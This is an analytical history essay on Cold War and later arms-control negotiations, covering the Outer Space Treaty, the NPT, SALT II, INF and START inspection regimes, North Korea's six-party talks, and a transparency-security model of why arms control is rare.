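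Neither power gave up a weapon it wanted. In a 1962 estimate, the CIA judged that for the rest of the decade a bomb in orbit would be less accurate, slower to use and more vulnerable than a missile on the ground. That September, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that orbiting such weapons was "just not a rational military strategy". According to a document released by the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, he added in the same speech that an American programme would be the greatest possible stimulus to a Soviet one. The United States never took an orbital bomb beyond the design stage.

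The Soviet Union was developing something close to an orbital nuclear weapon. Its fractional orbital bombardment system was a missile that would enter a low orbit and brake before completing a full circuit. It could approach the United States from the south, avoiding early-warning radars that faced north. Its first fully successful test took place two days before the Outer Space Treaty was signed.

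When McNamara announced the Soviet tests in November 1967, he said they did not violate the treaty because the missile did not complete an orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department disagreed. McNamara's conclusion was sound for another reason. The test missiles carried no nuclear warheads, and Article IV bans only the weapons themselves. But the treaty had not stopped the one system of this kind that Moscow wanted, and Washington chose not to object. Soviet testing ended in 1971. A Russian military report of 1991 attributed the programme's slowdown to weak American missile defences, not to the treaty.

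### The Irish resolution and the five principles of 1965

Ireland began raising the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. The Irish Government pointed out in a 1961 note that the General Assembly had passed the two previous resolutions without a dissenting vote. However, 26 states abstained on the 1960 resolution, *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*, while 68 voted for it. Some communist governments saw no need for a separate agreement. In 1959 the Czechoslovak delegate told an Assembly committee that the Soviet plan for general and complete disarmament would settle the problem.

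On 4 December 1961 the Assembly adopted a new Irish text, resolution 1665, by acclamation, which according to the Wilson Center let the Irish get round French objections. The resolution called for a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to relinquish control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them. Other states would promise not to make nuclear weapons or acquire control of them.

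Ronan (1961), in *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, reported to Dublin that an earlier Irish draft would have had nuclear powers promise "not to give nuclear weapons to non-nuclear States". The reference to control in the adopted wording was important because the United States kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe, some of them for allied forces to use in a war. American troops guarded the weapons in peacetime, so the United States could argue that it had not relinquished control.

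On 19 November 1965, the Assembly adopted resolution 2028 by 93 votes to none, with five abstentions. The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee sponsored the resolution, which set five principles for a non-proliferation treaty.

| Principle of 1965 | Result in the treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|
| No loopholes for spreading nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly | Bans on transferring, making or acquiring them (Articles I and II) |
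| An acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers | Access to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) and a duty to negotiate on disarmament (Article VI) |
| A step towards general and complete disarmament, and especially nuclear disarmament | Article VI |
| Workable provisions to make the treaty effective | Inspection of non-nuclear states (Article III) and a review conference after five years (Article VIII) |
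| No interference with regional nuclear-free zones | Article VII |

The call for an "acceptable balance" was as vague as the requirement of balance in the Agreed Principles of 1961. It was less of an obstacle because the balance was between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them, so the United States and the Soviet Union did not have to compare their own forces.

### NATO nuclear sharing

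NATO's nuclear arrangements were the main dispute between the two powers. In October 1961, an American diplomat had already warned the State Department in a cable that explaining the Irish resolution too much could "throw whole problem of NATO sharing arrangements" into the Assembly debate (U.S. Department of State, 1961).

The problem grew with an American proposal for a multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships that several NATO countries would own and crew together. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles. American officials hoped the fleet would give West Germany a share in nuclear defence, so that it would not want its own bomb. The Soviet government saw the fleet as a way of giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

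The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968) dates the first American draft treaty to 17 August 1965 and the first Soviet draft to 24 September. The American draft would have allowed an alliance force as long as no additional state or organisation gained independent power to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft would have banned any transfer of these weapons through an alliance and any share in their ownership or control.

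Johnson had stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and in late 1966 American and Soviet diplomats worked out a compromise. The United States gave up the option of joint ownership, and the Soviet Union stopped trying to outlaw the existing arrangements. Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes an alliance. It does not mention American weapons already stationed in Europe. Washington told its allies that these could stay, because it would not transfer control before a decision to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. Soviet diplomats knew of this interpretation and did not challenge it at the time.

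In 1966 the Soviet Union disliked American weapons in West Germany but could accept them as long as the Germans did not control them, so leaving them out of the text did not prevent a treaty. McCloy and Zorin had also left out a disputed issue in 1961, but that dispute returned as soon as their governments tried to write a treaty.

### Inspection of states without nuclear weapons

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records that Article III, on inspection, was blank because the two had not agreed on what it should say. They disagreed over Euratom, the nuclear agency of six West European countries, which had its own inspectors. Euratom's non-nuclear members wanted to keep that system, while the Soviet Union objected to letting American allies inspect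 themselves.

The revised draft of 18 January 1968 supplied the missing terms on inspection. It required each non-nuclear state to let the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspect all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. A state could negotiate the details with the agency individually or jointly with other states, which allowed Euratom to remain involved. The treaty could thus rely on an organisation that already had staff, rules and experience, whereas the disarmament drafts of 1962 had depended on an inspectorate that did not exist.

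The treaty did not require the nuclear powers to accept inspection. Sweden had proposed gradually extending inspection to their civilian plants, but the treaty left this out. The United States and Britain offered in December 1967 to open such plants voluntarily, and the Soviet Union made no similar offer until 1982. The espionage objection that had blocked every other inspection scheme never arose, because the treaty gave inspectors no right to enter a Soviet missile base or an American bomb factory.

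In practice the inspectors concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. Stevenson had described this danger thirty years earlier, when he argued against inspecting only what a state chose to show. The agency later obtained broader rights of access, but only in states that agreed to an additional protocol.

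### Article VI and the duty to negotiate

The goal of general and complete disarmament only narrowly stayed in the treaty. The drafts of August 1967 mentioned it in the preamble, which created no duty. Several governments objected. Mexico wanted to move the nuclear powers' declarations on disarmament into the binding articles, and Romania wanted those powers to commit to halting weapons production, reducing their stocks and finally destroying them. India insisted that the treaty stop the nuclear powers from making more weapons as well as stop other states from acquiring them.

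The January 1968 draft adopted something close to the Mexican idea, and a March revision added that the arms race should end "at an early date". Under Article VI, each party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on "a treaty on general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". The last phrase closely follows the 1961 text. But the article sets no deadline, no sequence for cuts and no limit on weapons, so it settles none of the questions on which the talks of the 1960s had failed.

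The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. It opened for signature on 1 July and entered into force in March 1970.

In July 1996, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted Article VI in an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. They treated this as a duty to achieve a result as well as to negotiate, and did not make it depend on general and complete disarmament.

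The text supports the court on the second point, since the article lists nuclear disarmament and general disarmament separately. The court's view that the duty requires a result is more open to question. The article refers only to pursuing negotiations, and no government can guarantee that others will agree to a treaty. But a duty to negotiate in good faith would mean little if a government could talk indefinitely with no intention of finishing. The opinion is not binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain for breaching Article VI. The court dismissed the case in 2016 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether Britain had complied.

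### Were these the easy cases?

Many scholars think the United States and the Soviet Union would never have signed the Outer Space Treaty if orbital weapons had been practical. Buono quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. Orbital bombs had little military value, which made agreement easier, as did the decision not to restrict missiles and spy satellites.

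The low military value of orbital bombs cannot fully explain the ban, because they were no more useful in October 1962, when Gromyko refused a ban, than in September 1963, when he offered one. Between those dates, Moscow had stopped tying the ban to American bases. The weapon's value was also disputed. The Joint Chiefs thought it might soon compete with land- and submarine-based missiles, and the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that it might strengthen deterrence. A ban was easier to agree on while neither side had such weapons to give up.

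The objection is stronger for the non-proliferation treaty. It did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to destroy any weapons or stop making new ones, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the 1980s. The main thing the United States gave up was the joint NATO fleet, which it had already stopped promoting. The treaty shows that the two rivals could cooperate to restrain other countries, which is different from restraining each other.

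The other countries still had to agree, however, and for some of them that meant a real sacrifice. Sweden had done serious research on a bomb of its own before it signed. The promises on peaceful technology and disarmament were part of what such countries got in return for signing, and some governments thought they were not enough. India never signed, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

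## Later cases: US-Soviet missile cuts and North Korea

The treaties of the 1960s let the United States and the Soviet Union keep every nuclear weapon they wanted. Like the earlier disarmament talks, two later negotiations started from an agreement in principle and aimed to get rid of existing weapons or weapons plants. In 1985 the two countries agreed in principle to halve their nuclear arms, and by 1991 they had signed two treaties. In 2005 six governments agreed to end North Korea's nuclear programme, but the agreement broke down over inspection three years later.

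### Vladivostok and SALT II

Before 1985, the two powers had tried to limit their long-range nuclear forces without inspectors. In a 1972 interim agreement, they froze their numbers of missile launchers until October 1977. On 23 and 24 November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met near Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a longer treaty. Under the terms in the State Department's *Aide-Mémoire*, each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry MIRVs, multiple warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. The two governments meant to sign the treaty in 1975.

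This outline was far more exact than the Agreed Principles. It defined balance as equal totals and let each side choose its own mix of missiles and bombers, so negotiators did not have to weigh one kind of force against another. But it did not mention a new Soviet bomber that the Americans called Backfire, which might or might not count as a heavy bomber. It also counted each longer-range missile carried on a bomber towards the total without specifying whether this rule covered cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft.

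The negotiators needed more than four years to deal with these two omissions. According to a history of the talks published by the Federation of American Scientists, President Jimmy Carter proposed deeper cuts in March 1977, along with an alternative that postponed both disputes. Moscow rejected both offers as inconsistent with the Vladivostok accord. The negotiators eventually divided the agreement, known as SALT II, into three parts. A treaty lasting until the end of 1985 set the totals, a protocol lasting until the end of 1981 covered cruise missiles and mobile launchers, and a statement of principles left the harder questions to the next round. Brezhnev separately promised to build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year.

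Each side would check the treaty by national technical means, such as satellites. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot count the warheads inside, so the negotiators agreed that once a government had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. A state with 300 such missiles, 200 of them with single warheads, would have to count all 300 as MIRVed. This overstated the number of MIRVed missiles but made it unnecessary to open silos for inspection. Both sides also agreed not to hide weapons from satellites or encrypt test signals in ways that would impede verification.

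Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments still promised to observe it as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan, who had criticised SALT as a candidate, kept to this arrangement while accusing the Soviet Union of violations. He abandoned it on 26 May 1986, by which time the treaty would have expired anyway. SALT II operated for about six years as a political commitment. The war in Afghanistan, rather than any omission by the negotiators, kept it from becoming binding.

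### From the Geneva statement to the INF Treaty

Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. In their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985), they called for early progress on "the principle of 50% reductions" in their nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and on an interim agreement about intermediate-range missiles. They left verification for the negotiators to settle.

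The statement's wording had some of the same faults as the 1961 text. It did not define which weapons the two sides would halve, and "appropriately applied" was as open to dispute as "balance" had been. But delegations were already negotiating in Geneva with detailed proposals from both sides, and the statement allowed them to reach agreement on one class of missiles before the rest.

For over a year the Soviet government would not take that opportunity, treating intermediate-range missiles, strategic arms and Reagan's planned missile defence as a single package. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show how this changed. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, urged him to "untie the package". He argued mainly that Reagan was weakened by scandal and had two years left, and that only a major new offer would get his administration to negotiate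 seriously. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, agreed the next day, apparently on a proposal from Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko had refused in October 1962 to separate a ban on weapons in space from the closing of American bases.

That spring Gorbachev also agreed to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new SS-23, although Soviet officials insisted that its range fell below the treaty's limit. Moscow was also worried about missiles that West Germany owned, but Washington refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute on 26 August by announcing that West Germany would scrap the missiles, so the treaty did not have to mention them.

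Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to *Milestones*, a history on the State Department's website, it was the first treaty between the two countries that required them to destroy existing weapons instead of only limiting future ones.

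| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union thus gave up more than two missiles for every American one. The United States had refused an early cut to zero in delivery vehicles in 1962, when it was ahead, but the Soviet Union accepted a cut to zero in 1987 even though it was ahead in these missiles. The American missiles in Europe could hit Soviet targets within minutes, so the Soviet Union had good reason to accept. Its military supported the treaty for this reason, although many officers objected to including the shorter-range missiles.

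### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), who both worked in the Soviet Foreign Ministry, described the change in *Verification*. They thought Soviet caution had been understandable while the United States was ahead, but that the refusal became "an anachronism" once the two sides reached parity around 1970. They also suggested that it had kept the Soviet Union from getting better-verified agreements during the 1970s.

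This fits the transparency-security trade-off, because by 1970 the Soviet Union no longer depended on secrecy to protect a handful of missiles. But parity came some fifteen years before the policy changed, so parity cannot be the whole explanation. Kokeyev and Androsov credited the leaders who took power in 1985 with the rest of the change, but they were officials serving those leaders and had reason to give them credit.

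Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, supports them on this point. The conference negotiated ways to reduce the risk of war in Europe. Gorbachev publicly offered on-site inspection in January 1986, but Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy changed little at first. Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm then had to overcome opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta rejects the idea that the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April was decisive. In September the Soviet Union accepted a Stockholm agreement that for the first time gave foreign inspectors an automatic right to examine conventional forces deep inside its territory (Los Angeles Times, *Europe Security Pact Approved*).

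The INF Treaty's total ban also made verification easier to agree on. The Americans had first proposed posting inspectors at missile factories when each side expected to keep 100 intermediate-range warheads. After Gorbachev accepted the ban, they asked for less inspection. "It is easier to detect cheating if there are no missiles around", an American spokeswoman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Finding a single banned missile would be enough to show a violation, as Baruch had argued about atomic plants in 1946. The quarrel over inspecting retained forces also largely disappeared for this class of missile, because neither side kept any.

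In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and American negotiators were surprised when the Soviets accepted. Some Americans had begun to worry about spies. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, asked in the Los Angeles Times (1987) whether the benefits of a permanent Soviet presence in the United States would outweigh the risk of espionage. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, answered that the more open country had more to learn from mutual access. Kokeyev and Androsov noticed that some governments that had long demanded inspection were now asking for exceptions.

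### How INF inspection worked

The two governments began by exchanging lists of all their missiles, launchers and support sites as of 1 November 1987. They updated the lists when the treaty came into force on 1 June 1988 and reported later movements and destruction. The missiles and their equipment were spread over roughly 160 sites in the two countries and on their allies' territory, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

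Inspectors then checked the starting figures, a step the Soviet side had refused to allow in the 1960 talks. For 60 days from 1 July 1988, teams of ten compared each site with the list. According to the American inspection agency's own history, hosted by FAS, American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31. The teams counted missiles and launchers, and special teams measured and weighed an example of each type so that later inspectors would know what to look for.

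After that, inspectors watched as crews burned, crushed, exploded or cut up the missiles. They did not see any nuclear warheads destroyed, because the treaty let each side remove the warheads first and keep them.

Up to 30 inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk plant still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a stage very similar to one in the banned SS-20. Any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to leave by one gate, where the inspectors could weigh and measure it. Up to eight times a year, they could have a missile container opened. Elsewhere, inspectors used detectors that could tell the two missiles apart by their neutron radiation, without opening anything (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

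Finally, each side could make short-notice visits to listed sites, including ones that had closed. It could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A visit went as follows:

1. The inspecting government gave at least 16 hours' notice of its team's arrival in the country, without naming the site.
2. Between 4 and 24 hours after landing, the team named the site.
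3. Within an hour, the host had to stop any missiles, launchers or support equipment from leaving it.
4. The host had to bring the team there within nine hours of learning which site it was.
5. The team could search for up to 24 hours and inspect any vehicle large enough to hide a banned item.

The third step was meant to stop a government from driving its missiles away before inspectors arrived. One base was much easier to seal than the zones proposed in 1962. The inspectors reported only facts, and governments decided whether a violation had occurred. A joint commission in Geneva handled disputes.

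Inspectors had no right to visit unlisted places, so Stevenson's fear that a state might rearm in secret still applied. An American official quoted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* admitted that the system could not rule out hidden missiles on Soviet territory. As with bombs in orbit, the risk was tolerable because both powers kept large arsenals of other nuclear weapons. The treaty also banned test flights, which other countries could detect from afar, so a secret force would have become less reliable over time.

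The order of the cuts caused less trouble than in 1962. Both sides had to eliminate their shorter-range missiles within 18 months. They had to cut their intermediate-range missiles to a common limit of 200 warheads within 29 months and to zero within three years. No council voted on whether to begin the second phase, so the timetable was automatic, as Soviet diplomats had wanted in the 1960s. But inspectors checked the starting figures and monitored the cuts throughout, as the Americans had wanted.

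### START and the expiry of New START

Reaching agreement on strategic arms took longer. At the December 1987 summit the two leaders told their negotiators to finish a treaty "implementing the principle of 50 per cent reductions", preferably in time to sign it in the first half of 1988 (United Nations). The two countries did not sign the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until 31 July 1991. One cause of the delay was that Moscow made the treaty conditional on limits on missile defence until September 1989.

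START limited each side to 1,600 strategic delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, with seven years to make the cuts. Both sides would still have large forces afterward, so START let inspectors visit missile bases and check how many warheads a selected missile carried. This was close to the right to inspect retained forces that McCloy had agreed to drop from principle 6. The treaty entered into force in December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

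The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, and saw little agreement on what should follow.

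When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman complained in late September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday". The American ambassador to NATO has suggested that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers is possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026).

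In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same sentence in their 1985 Geneva statement, where they also named a percentage for cuts and told negotiators already at work to speed up. As of November 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian nuclear forces, and no inspectors check them.

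### The 2005 Joint Statement on North Korea

North Korea's dispute with nuclear inspectors began long before 2005. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, and less than 100 grams. The agency analysed samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision and, under a 1994 deal with the United States, froze its reactor. The deal collapsed after Washington accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and in January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the treaty.

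That August, China began hosting talks with North and South Korea, the United States, Japan and Russia. On 19 September 2005 the six governments issued a Joint Statement of principles. North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and to returning to the treaty and to inspection "at an early date". The United States declared that it had no nuclear weapons in Korea and no intention of attacking. The other parties offered energy aid and agreed to discuss, "at an appropriate time", giving North Korea a light-water reactor, a type less suited to making bomb material. The six governments would carry out these steps in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

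Under this rule neither side would have to trust the other much, because each step would be met with one in return. But the parties had to agree which actions matched, and the statement did not pair them. Some were hard to pair, because a government can restore sanctions in a day, while a state that has handed over its plutonium may need years to replace it.

The parties disagreed almost at once. In his closing remarks the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said that the appropriate time for discussing a reactor would come only after North Korea had eliminated its weapons and programmes, let others verify this, and rejoined the treaty. The next day North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States should not even dream of the North giving up its weapons before it received the reactor. The negotiators of 1962 had also disagreed about the order of steps, but this dispute was over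 a single phrase, which each government had accepted because it could interpret it in its own favour.

A dispute outside the talks made this worse. Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea stayed away from the talks for most of the following year, and on 9 October 2006 it tested its first nuclear weapon.

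### The action plans of 2007

The test led both sides to resume talks. They agreed to two action plans that set out a short list of matching steps with dates, which the Joint Statement had lacked.

| Plan and deadline | North Korea's steps | Steps by the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2007, within 60 days | Shut down and seal the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and readmit inspectors | 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil |
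| 3 October 2007, by 31 December | Disable three plants at Yongbyon and declare all nuclear programmes | The rest of an aid package worth up to a million tons of oil, and American moves to take North Korea off the list of state sponsors of terrorism |

The first plan worked, but three months late, because North Korea would not act until it had recovered the money from Macau. It closed the reactor in July 2007. American specialists then went to Yongbyon to oversee disabling the plants, which meant removing enough equipment that a restart would take many months. These steps succeeded because each was small, visible and matched with something the other side could deliver quickly. They were also reversible, so neither side risked much by going first.

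North Korea missed the December deadline for the declaration and did not submit it until 26 June 2008. The next day it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. President George W. Bush told Congress that he intended to remove North Korea from the terrorism list, which he could do after 45 days.

The October plan had required a "complete and correct declaration", but North Korea's declaration dealt mainly with plutonium and did not give the number of bombs. North Korea addressed American suspicions about uranium enrichment and nuclear help to Syria only in a separate, confidential understanding, in which it acknowledged the concerns without admitting to either activity. Press reports put the declared plutonium at 30 to 40 kilograms, while American estimates ran up to about 50. At five or six kilograms a bomb, a gap of ten kilograms would be enough for about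 two weapons, a large share of an arsenal that could have held no more than about ten.

### The breakdown over sampling

Neither action plan explained how anyone would check the declaration. In July 2008 the six parties agreed that experts would visit sites, read documents, interview technicians, and use any other method that all six accepted. The United States also wanted to take samples. Waste from the reprocessing plant and graphite from the reactor's core can show how long the reactor ran and how much plutonium it produced, even if the written records are false. Samples had exposed North Korea's false declaration of 1992, so both governments knew what sampling could reveal.

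When the 45 days ended in August, Washington kept North Korea on the list because the North had not yet agreed to a verification plan. North Korea objected that the October plan had not made agreeing to one a condition for removal. The text supports that complaint, although a declaration nobody could check would have been of little use. North Korea stopped disabling the plants and in September barred inspectors from the reprocessing plant.

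Hill flew to Pyongyang in early October. On 11 October the United States announced that North Korea had agreed to sampling, and to visits to undeclared sites by mutual consent, and took it off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But part of this agreement was only oral, and in November North Korea's foreign ministry said it had accepted nothing beyond visits, documents and interviews. At a meeting in Beijing from 8 to 11 December, the American side asked for a written protocol that included sampling, and North Korea refused. Washington said fuel shipments would not continue without a protocol. The six parties have not held another round of talks since. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors, and it tested a second bomb on 25 May.

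This closely resembles what happened in September 1961. McCloy had claimed the right to inspect retained forces in a letter that did not bind Zorin. Hill accepted an agreement in which the disputed point rested on a conversation, and North Korea denied it within weeks. In both cases inspectors could see what the state chose to give up, and the dispute was over what it might still have. North Korea, like the Soviet Union in 1961, had a small arsenal and reason to hide its exact size. But it had a weaker case for calling inspection espionage, because a sample of reactor graphite does not show where a bomb is stored.

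The Korean talks lacked other features of the 1960s negotiations. Only one party was supposed to disarm, and the others would provide oil, security promises and diplomatic recognition in return, so the negotiators did not have to compare rival arsenals or choose between percentage cuts and equal ceilings. From the start of the action plans, the parties also took partial steps instead of waiting for a complete treaty, and they carried out those steps for about a year. INF negotiators had settled the inspection rules in writing before either side destroyed a missile, but the parties to the Korean talks had already given much of what they could offer by the time they took up inspection rules.

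A better protocol might not have saved the agreement if North Korea never meant to give up its weapons. Outsiders cannot determine from the negotiating record whether it did, just as they cannot determine Stalin's intentions in 1946. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which they said held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant was inside the fuel factory that American specialists had helped disable, and Hecker doubted that North Korea could have built it so quickly without years of earlier work.

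## What separates principles that became binding from those that did not

Outsiders can compare features of the negotiations such as what each agreement covered and who could check compliance, even though they may never know what Stalin or the North Korean leadership intended.

| Case | Scope | Visible from outside? | Who bore the burden | Who lost most from the first step | Hardest dispute | Verifying body | Outcome |
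|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Principles, 1961 | All forces and weapons | No | All states | Soviet draft: United States; US draft: Soviet Union | Postponed (retained forces) | Planned, never created | No treaty |
| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests, except underground | Yes | All parties, lightly | Neither power | Left out (underground tests) | None | Treaty |
| Outer space, 1963 to 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in space, military use of the Moon | Launches yes, cargo no | All parties, lightly | Neither power | Dropped (foreign bases, launch inspection) | None | Treaty |
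| Non-proliferation, 1961 to 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Partly | States without nuclear weapons | The same states | Settled (NATO fleet) | Atomic energy agency, already running | Treaty |
| SALT II, 1974 to 1979 | Long-range launchers and bombers | Mostly | Both powers | Neither by much | Partly settled, the rest left to later talks | No inspectors | Signed, never ratified, observed until 1986 |
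| INF, 1985 to 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | Partly | Both, the Soviet Union more | Soviet Union | Settled in writing (inspection) | The two governments' own inspectors | Treaty, ended 2019 |
| START, 1985 to 1991 | Long-range nuclear forces | Partly | Both powers | Neither by much | Dropped (link to missile defence) | The two governments' own inspectors | Treaty |
| North Korea, 2005 | One state's nuclear programme | No | North Korea, in return for aid | Neither by much | Postponed (sampling) | Atomic energy agency, already running | Collapsed in 2008 |

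Having a verifying body does not separate the successes from the failures. The test ban and the space treaty became binding without one, while the North Korean agreement collapsed even though international inspectors were at work there. Narrow scope seems to help, since the broadest programme produced nothing, but it was not enough in North Korea, where the talks covered only one country's weapons.

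The column on the hardest dispute best separates the principles that became binding from those that did not. In 1961 and 2005, governments announced an agreement while they still disagreed about inspection, and neither agreement could work without inspection. In most of the other cases, negotiators either settled their main dispute or removed it from the agreement. They could remove underground tests from a test ban because a ban on tests in the atmosphere works even if nobody ever agrees about underground ones. Disputes over inspection could only be postponed, because a state cannot safely disarm without knowing what its rival still has.

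This pattern partly reflects hindsight, because historians identify the hardest dispute partly by seeing where the talks broke down. SALT II is also an imperfect fit, because its negotiators left difficult questions to the next round, yet both governments observed the agreement for years.

### The transparency-security trade-off

World military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states spend so much when an agreement to stop would leave both better off. The usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting its rival inspect.

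In one model of arms control, one state might arm in secret while the other watches it. They bargain repeatedly, and the watching state can respond to cheating by arming or attacking. Inspections make secret arming easier to catch, but they can also teach the watching state things that would help it in a war or an arms race. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires revealing more than that, no deal is possible.

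In a simplified version with invented numbers, a state gains 60 if it cheats successfully and loses benefits worth 40 if it is caught. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, the state has no expected gain from cheating as long as 40p is at least 60(1 − p), which means that p must be at least 60 per cent. But each percentage point of detection also reveals the position of one of the state's 100 missiles, and its rival would be tempted to attack if it knew the positions of more than 40. The state can therefore accept at most a 40 per cent chance of detection, which is below the 60 per cent needed to deter cheating, so there is no deal.

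| Situation | Minimum detection | Maximum safe detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 per cent | 40 per cent | No |
| A new sensor reveals half as many missile positions | 60 per cent | 80 per cent | Yes |
| Both sides keep large forces, so successful cheating is worth only 20 | 33 per cent | 40 per cent | Yes |
| Satellites alone catch 60 per cent of cheating | 60 per cent | No inspection needed | Yes |

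Coe and Vaynman also find that, in their model, fear of cheating blocks agreement only when inspection is itself dangerous. If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough inspection, the slower side would learn of cheating as soon as it began, so it would be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would have saved money until then.

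They test this on cases outside the nuclear talks of the 1960s. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies could see it, whereas a government could quickly convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. Checking those factories would have required inspectors, and the British Admiralty objected that inspectors might discover stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

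Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but a state can have good reason to refuse inspectors access even when it has no weapons to hide.

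The model fits much of the comparison table. Governments could monitor the test ban from outside, and the non-proliferation treaty kept inspectors out of the nuclear powers' military plants. For the INF Treaty, negotiators gave up "anytime, anywhere" inspections and used a sensor at one factory gate, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

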